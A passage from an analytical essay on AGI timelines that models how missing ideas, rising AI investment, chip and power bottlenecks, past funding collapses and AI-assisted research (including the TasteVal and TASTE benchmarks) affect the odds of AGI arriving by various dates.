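| | Exactly three ideas | One, three or five |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of outcomes | 14 to 31 years | 8 to 35 years |
| Chance within ten years | 13% | 28% |
| Chance of more than 50 years | 5% | 10% |

Most of the 28% comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing. Someone who thinks AGI probably needs several more ideas can therefore still have good reason to prepare for it to arrive within ten years, unless they are confident that it needs several.

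### Whether a new paradigm would start from scratch

After somebody has the idea, researchers still have to turn it into a working system. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this will take less time than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of those years went into scaling up, which the companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain.

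Ready computing could save a lot of time. If one idea is missing and the average wait for it is eight years, the chance of AGI within ten years is 31% if development takes seven years, because the idea has to arrive in the first three. If development takes two years, the chance is 63%. But if three ideas are needed in sequence, each with the same average wait, saving the same five years only raises the chance from under 1% to 8%, so ready computing can't make up for several missing ideas.

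Alexander expects the labs to stay with LLMs for as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume where it left off, at the same speed. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the present trend, whether or not LLMs themselves lead to AGI.

This second claim is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that a good enough proposal will exist when LLMs stall. Alexander's own use of Lindy's law gives an advance as important as the transformer only an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Such an advance might already exist unrecognised, but labs that put nearly all their money into LLMs are not developing many alternatives. DeepMind is a partial exception, since Hassabis says it pursues new architectures as well as scaling. Sutton has said that funding for fundamental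 AI research is hard to get.

Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, which roughly match it but don't clearly beat it. Perhaps scale matters more than design, in which case progress won't depend on finding a new design. Or perhaps all these designs share one flaw, and the labs have no real alternative ready.

Existing equipment also helps more if the new paradigm resembles the old one. Software for running a job on thousands of machines would be useful for almost any approach, but chips and programs tuned for deep learning might not be. A system that learned from its own experience could need data that nobody has collected.

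Byrnes points out that in 2018 LLMs were the subject of a few obscure papers, and the best AI systems couldn't pass a science test for 14-year-olds. Seven years later, LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. He suggests starting from roughly even odds that the next paradigm will take seven years or less to get from obscure papers to AGI. He also expects today's computing and software to make the process quicker than it was for LLMs.

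Critics reply that the example doesn't show a paradigm reaching AGI, since Byrnes himself insists that LLMs had not done so after those seven years. They add that the mathematics behind backpropagation dates from 1970, but deep learning's first great success, in image recognition, came only in 2012. This delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because computers were too slow for most of those 42 years, and Alexander's argument is that they no longer are. Hassabis's experience also supports a quick development phase. DeepMind's first game-playing system went months without winning a point at Pong, but soon after its first point it was winning whole games. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that once something in AI works at all, there is usually a way to improve it.

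Byrnes also believes that human-level AI might need no more than one gaming graphics card. If so, development could be very fast, and the giant data centres would hardly matter. But it would also be harder to explain why nobody has found the method, since thousands of people own the equipment. He answers that some valuable inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, came much later than they could have. Such examples are easy to collect, but they don't show how often inventions come late.

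### If current progress fizzles

Many people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have done so well. If LLMs stalled, it would be natural to conclude that AGI is far away, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without finding a core algorithm for intelligence.

The best reply is that computing is becoming cheap enough for small groups to try many different ideas at about the scale on which a person learns, which was never possible before. By one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost $30,000 by 2030. If AGI needs roughly that much computing, the next ten years are an unusually promising time to look for it. If it needs closer to what evolution used, which is many factors of ten more, cheap experiments help much less.

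A 2025 estimate based on this argument put the chance of AGI at around 20% over the following ten years if current progress fizzles. This was a judgement, not a model output, and the person who made it added that much depends on how the fizzling happens. The estimate is equivalent to a hazard rate of a little over 2% a year. At that rate, if a single idea were missing, the average wait for it would be about 45 years instead of the eight assumed above.

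### Whether basic science allows any date

Some sceptics reject all such numbers. The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's argument against predicting discoveries, and adds that extending a trend without explaining what causes it amounts to believing in magic. On this view, nobody understands the basic science that AGI requires, so a guess that AGI is 30 years away is no better founded than a guess of 120.

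This is a fair warning about the eight-year figure and any other average forecasters choose, but it counts against late dates as much as early ones. People who take this view often add that AGI is extremely unlikely to arrive soon, and one of them put the chance within seven years at well under 0.1%. A probability that low can't follow from ignorance, because it requires a definite belief about how much is missing.

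If each of the six problems on the list needed its own idea, and researchers had to find the ideas one after another, the chance of having them all within seven years would be about 0.03%, still assuming eight years for each. If researchers could look for all six at once, the chance would be 4%. Even a one-in-ten chance that only one idea is missing would add about 6 percentage points, or 2 if development then took another five years. To stay below 0.1%, a sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that AI needs more than one idea, or have a good reason to think that a single idea will take far longer than eight years.

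## What rising investment does to the odds in AI

Many people expect the wait for a missing idea to be shorter than the eight years assumed in those examples, because companies are spending so much on AI. Whether they are right depends on how long spending keeps growing and what the money buys.

### The inputs in late 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes largely from better chips, which do about 49% more work per dollar each year.

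The companies' total spending is also at a record high. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the blogger Fitzgerald (2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which goes mostly on data centres and their chips. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the companies expect $720–740 billion for the whole year. Much of this equipment serves customers, so the total greatly overstates what the companies spend on research.

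The number of researchers has grown more slowly. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 by March 2025, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. The table's figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Growth per year |
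|---|---|
| Computing used in leading training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| Cost of leading training runs | 3.5 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending of the four companies, to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.8 times |
| OpenAI's staff, 2021 to early 2025 | About 1.8 times |
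| Machine-learning papers | 1.4 times |

The rows for staff and papers probably matter most to someone who thinks AI still needs a new idea, because until recently only people had such ideas. Even staff and papers have grown much faster than the 11% a year Davidson assumed for AI research in 2021. If research effort has grown as fast as the number of these papers since 2020 and continues to do so, his researcher-year method gives a roughly 14% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 5% at 11% growth. But the number of papers is a poor measure of effort, and many papers only apply existing methods.

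### Davidson's spending range

Davidson's lower figure for the most expensive training run by 2036 was $100 million. He considered it cautious because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He thought his aggressive figure, $100 billion, was plausible only if earlier systems had shown that they could make money. He gave the cautious figure very slightly more weight.

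Companies passed the cautious figure about ten years early. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, estimates that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. If GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the record is now near $400 million. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $100 billion around the end of 2030. But the tenfold rise since GPT-4 is only about a doubling each year, and at that rate the cost wouldn't reach $100 billion until 2034.

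A single training run costs a small part of what a company spends on developing models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, including experiments and failed attempts, according to Epoch AI.

The computing used to train AI models has also grown faster than the cautious forecast. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is an increase of 3.2 factors of ten. Davidson's cautious case allowed for 3.3 factors of ten between 2020 and 2036, so nearly all of that growth had happened by 2025. Newer models may well have used more, but companies now publish little about their training.

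One of his methods gave each further tenfold increase in computing a 4% chance of producing AGI, as estimated before any had failed to do so. About 5.7 such increases have now happened without producing AGI as he defined it. That leaves 77% of the probability, so the next increase has a chance of 4/77, or 5%. The growth remaining in his aggressive case has a 16% chance of producing AGI, compared with 28% for all of that growth in 2020. If computing instead keeps growing fivefold a year until 2036, the chance is about 36%. The fast growth so far has therefore not raised the forecast by itself, and the forecast goes up only if the growth continues.

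### Bottlenecks around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that AI computing power can't keep growing at its current rate for long. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. For years AI could take production capacity from mobile phones. Once AI's share has doubled again, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, and those need lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. 80,000 Hours estimates that from 2029 ASML might be able to support world chip production growing by only 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power will grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with about 200% now.

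Electricity is another constraint. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. The supply of researchers could also run short in the early 2030s. The essay estimates that if computing and the number of researchers both grow much more slowly, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

Two other limits may arrive sooner. Companies have been training each model for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to this. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs won't be worthwhile. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing. If a company with 10% of the total grew its computing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have half of the total in about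 three and a half years and could not keep up that pace for much longer. Epoch AI also says that growth at the top companies will eventually depend on how much computing the whole industry can build.

The same is true of staff. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extends the hiring trends to July 2047 and gets 32 billion employees at OpenAI and 600 billion at Anthropic. These absurd numbers show that the present growth must end before then, though the paper finds no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

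Slower growth lowers the yearly chance of success even if total effort stays very large, for the same reason that frozen spending does. In Davidson's method, the current chance is about 3.6% a year with fivefold growth. If that growth continues for three years and then drops to 50% a year, the chance falls to about 1%. 80,000 Hours reaches the same conclusion without this calculation. It says that if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032, the yearly chance of getting it falls substantially.

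The essay's own odds imply a smaller initial drop. It gives 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036 and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, the hazard rate is about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. The large drop would come only after 2035. The author warns that these odds can move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so they are hardly precise enough to date a peak.

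The bottlenecks could also ease. TSMC has invested about $150 billion over the past five years, less than the four American companies now spend in a single quarter. If AI earned trillions of dollars a year, chip makers would have the money and the incentive to expand much faster. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price for it. AI systems might also relieve the shortage of researchers by doing the research themselves. There are good reasons to expect slower growth around 2030, but it would be a mistake to treat that year as a deadline.

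### Whether the money will last

Companies could also stop increasing their spending before they run out of chips. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, shows capital spending by the largest data-centre companies rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then barely growing. The chart includes analysts' forecasts to 2030.

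The table shows the yearly chance of a breakthrough given these amounts, if difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.3. The third column counts all dollars since 2020 equally. The fourth also assumes that each dollar buys 49% more computing every year.

| Year | Capital spending | Chance that year, counting dollars | Chance that year, counting computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 14% | 25% |
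| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 12% | 22% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 9% | 18% |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 7% | 14% |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 6% | 14% |

Nobody knows the right value of α, and capital spending is a crude measure of research, so the size of these chances means little. Their decline is more informative. The chance of success falls by roughly half between 2026 and 2030, even though spending rises by over 50%. Better chips make the decline smaller but don't prevent it.

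The analysts may be wrong about the levelling off. In January 2026 the four companies on Fitzgerald's list expected to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised that forecast by at least $80 billion. Forecasts for 2030 deserve even less confidence than these forecasts for a single year.

There are signs of strain, however. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $7 billion, the lowest in ten years, according to 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), a Chinese news report on their summer results. Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays its running costs and capital spending. Google's was negative for the first time since it went public. In the same three months, Google, Meta and Microsoft took on nearly $900 billion of new commitments for equipment, buildings and power, some of them due over many years.

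The companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for this. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of AI financing was making the world's financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the biggest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already noted that AI companies would need outside finance for about half of their infrastructure spending over five years. If lenders lost confidence, spending could therefore fall much faster than if companies were using only their own profits.

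AI research has lost its funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Britain then ended support for AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut its AI grants in the early 1970s, partly because of disappointing work on speech recognition. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain, the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI funding again soon afterwards.

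AI funding has collapsed twice in the 70 years since 1956, which gives a rate of about 4.2% a year by Laplace's rule. Suppose that AI needs one idea, which would take eight years to arrive on average while funding lasts, a rate of 12.5% a year. The chance that it arrives before the next collapse is then 12.5/(12.5 + 4.2), or 75%. If the idea's rate of arrival is 2% a year instead, the chance is 32%.

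Those earlier collapses mostly involved government grants, and the systems had few paying customers. Today's companies have large revenues. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized sales tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's grew even faster. This revenue makes a complete collapse less likely, but it doesn't protect research that has no prospect of sales. It also has to keep growing for the companies to repay the debt.

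A collapse would not reduce the hazard rate to zero either. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits, using a design that later dominated image recognition. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a form of long-term memory, which companies used for speech and translation two decades later. Both ideas came during or just after the second collapse, and neither could be fully used until enough computing power and data were available many years later. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and nobody can count the ideas that people would have had with more money, but they are a reason to doubt that new ideas in AI follow spending closely.

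### How much reaches other approaches

Someone who thinks LLMs will lead to AGI can count nearly all AI research as relevant effort. But if they think AGI needs a different paradigm, total investment hardly matters, and they have to estimate how much of it goes to people looking for one.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, complained in 2024 that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought AI had progressed faster around 2015, with far fewer researchers, because they were exploring more directions. One sceptic guesses that about 99% of the capital invested in AI over three years went into turning LLMs into products. He admits this is only a vague impression, and no company publishes the figures needed to check it.

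New laboratories have nevertheless raised large sums for other approaches. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025. It has published almost nothing about its methods, but Sutskever has said that the age of scaling is giving way to an age of research. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced $230 million in funding in September 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

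These sums come to a little over $4 billion in about 18 months, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Looking for an idea costs much less than using it on a large scale, though, so that is probably the wrong comparison. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 took under a week to train on two gaming graphics cards. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took three and a half days on eight chips. A billion dollars pays for an enormous number of experiments of that size. The sceptics are right that other approaches get a small share of the money, but that doesn't mean these approaches are underfunded.

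Predicting a new paradigm from total spending also requires knowing the share that goes to other approaches. Capital spending by Vanguard's group of companies rose eightfold between 2020 and 2026, which is three doublings. If each doubling of research raises the hazard rate for a new paradigm by 20% to 50%, as evidence from other fields suggests, eight times as much research would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.4. But if the share going to other approaches fell from 10% to 1% over the same period, their funding would have fallen by a fifth, and the hazard rate would be slightly lower than in 2020.

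One commentator started from past breakthroughs instead, assuming that research at the level of the 2010s produces one major conceptual advance per decade. He raised this rate to account for today's larger number of researchers and their AI tools, and lowered it because many newcomers repeat old work or design weaker experiments. He concluded that the next breakthrough might take four to six years instead of eight to twelve. His adjustments are guesses, but he was right to consider what researchers work on as well as how many there are. A thousand new researchers who all improve LLMs add little to the chance of finding a replacement for them.

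### AI systems that choose experiments

Investment might also lead to new ideas if AI systems become good researchers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the price customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. But writing code is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher's output rises by a factor of only about 1.8, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

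Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the system under test described experiments in words, and a separate AI program, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

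The main score compares how much computing human experts and AI systems use to reach the same result. If the best expert reached a result after 20 hours and the AI system after 10, the system scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

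This is good evidence that AI now does one important part of research as efficiently as skilled people, and much more cheaply. But the gain has been mainly in speed. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the quality of the final results, measured without regard to computing, doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

They then looked for new ideas by having an AI model with access to the literature sort 540 of the systems' final submissions into four groups. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed a part, and "invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented. The same check on about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best runs also found none.

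The human experts did no better. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. Apparently, either forty hours on one chip is too little to invent something, or careful use of known methods works so well on these tasks that nobody needs to. The test therefore can't show whether AI systems are worse than people at having new ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, which favours the AI systems. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a small test of this in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, so the systems had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54,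 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. These drops support the view that AI is weaker on open-ended work, though with only four tasks neither is statistically significant. They give no sign that the gap is growing, because the newer model lost about half of its score and the older one lost slightly more.

Choosing which problems to work on is even more open-ended. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time. But the experts' preferences are themselves an unreliable standard. Before the experts discussed the pairs and left out those they were unsure about, their ratings predicted other researchers'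 choices only 53% of the time. It is hard to train an AI system to recognise promising proposals if experts can barely agree on which ones are promising.

### If each idea brings the next one sooner

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out what a feedback loop like the one Amodei describes would mean for forecasting. In its model, ideas arrive at random, and each one multiplies the system's capability, which raises the rate at which the next idea arrives. If the feedback is strong enough, the waits between ideas shrink so fast that infinitely many ideas arrive in a finite time. No real process could do that, so the date when it happens in the model only marks a period of extremely fast progress.

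Suppose that all ideas are the same size, that the average wait for the next idea is w, and that each later wait is on average q times as long as the one before it, with q below 1. Then

average time remaining = w / (1 − q),

standard deviation / average = √((1 − q) / (1 + q)).

If w is one year and q is 0.8, the average time remaining is five years, with a standard deviation of about 20 months. After ten more ideas, the average wait for the next is under six weeks and the average time remaining is about six months. The standard deviation has fallen to about two months, but it is still a third of the time remaining. Even for someone who knows w and q exactly, the forecast is no more accurate relative to the time remaining than it was at the start.

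The acceleration is also hard to notice early. Li and colleagues calculate how many ideas someone would have to observe to tell acceleration from a steady rate with a 5% chance of error. Their approximation gives about nine ideas if each one raises the rate by 25%, and about 24 if each raises it by 5%. Real observers would need more, because they don't know the starting rate or agree on what counts as one idea. In a version of the model with a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, progress still speeds up but never becomes infinite.

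Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI. Their model also rests on the disputed assumption that a better system always finds the next idea sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn show the effect of accepting this assumption. When they put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better choice of experiments alone could keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because TasteVal's tasks are far smaller than real research at the leading companies, and its trend might not carry over.

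AI systems have produced new ideas in mathematics. A new learning method is harder to check than a proof, but researchers can train a small system with it and measure the result. However, methods that work on a small scale often fail on a large one. Research on the missing ideas for AGI is therefore easier to check than philosophy and harder to check than mathematics, and AI's advantage in it will probably also fall between its advantages in those two fields.

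How much AI shortens the wait for a missing idea depends on what causes the wait. Suppose the average wait is eight years and AI lets researchers test proposals ten times faster. If testing would have taken half of that time, the wait falls to 4.4 years. If testing would have taken only a tenth, because the hard part is thinking of the right proposal, the wait falls only to 7.3 years. TasteVal is evidence of faster testing. Better evidence that AI can produce new paradigms would be a learning method that an AI system proposed and that leading companies then adopted in place of their own.
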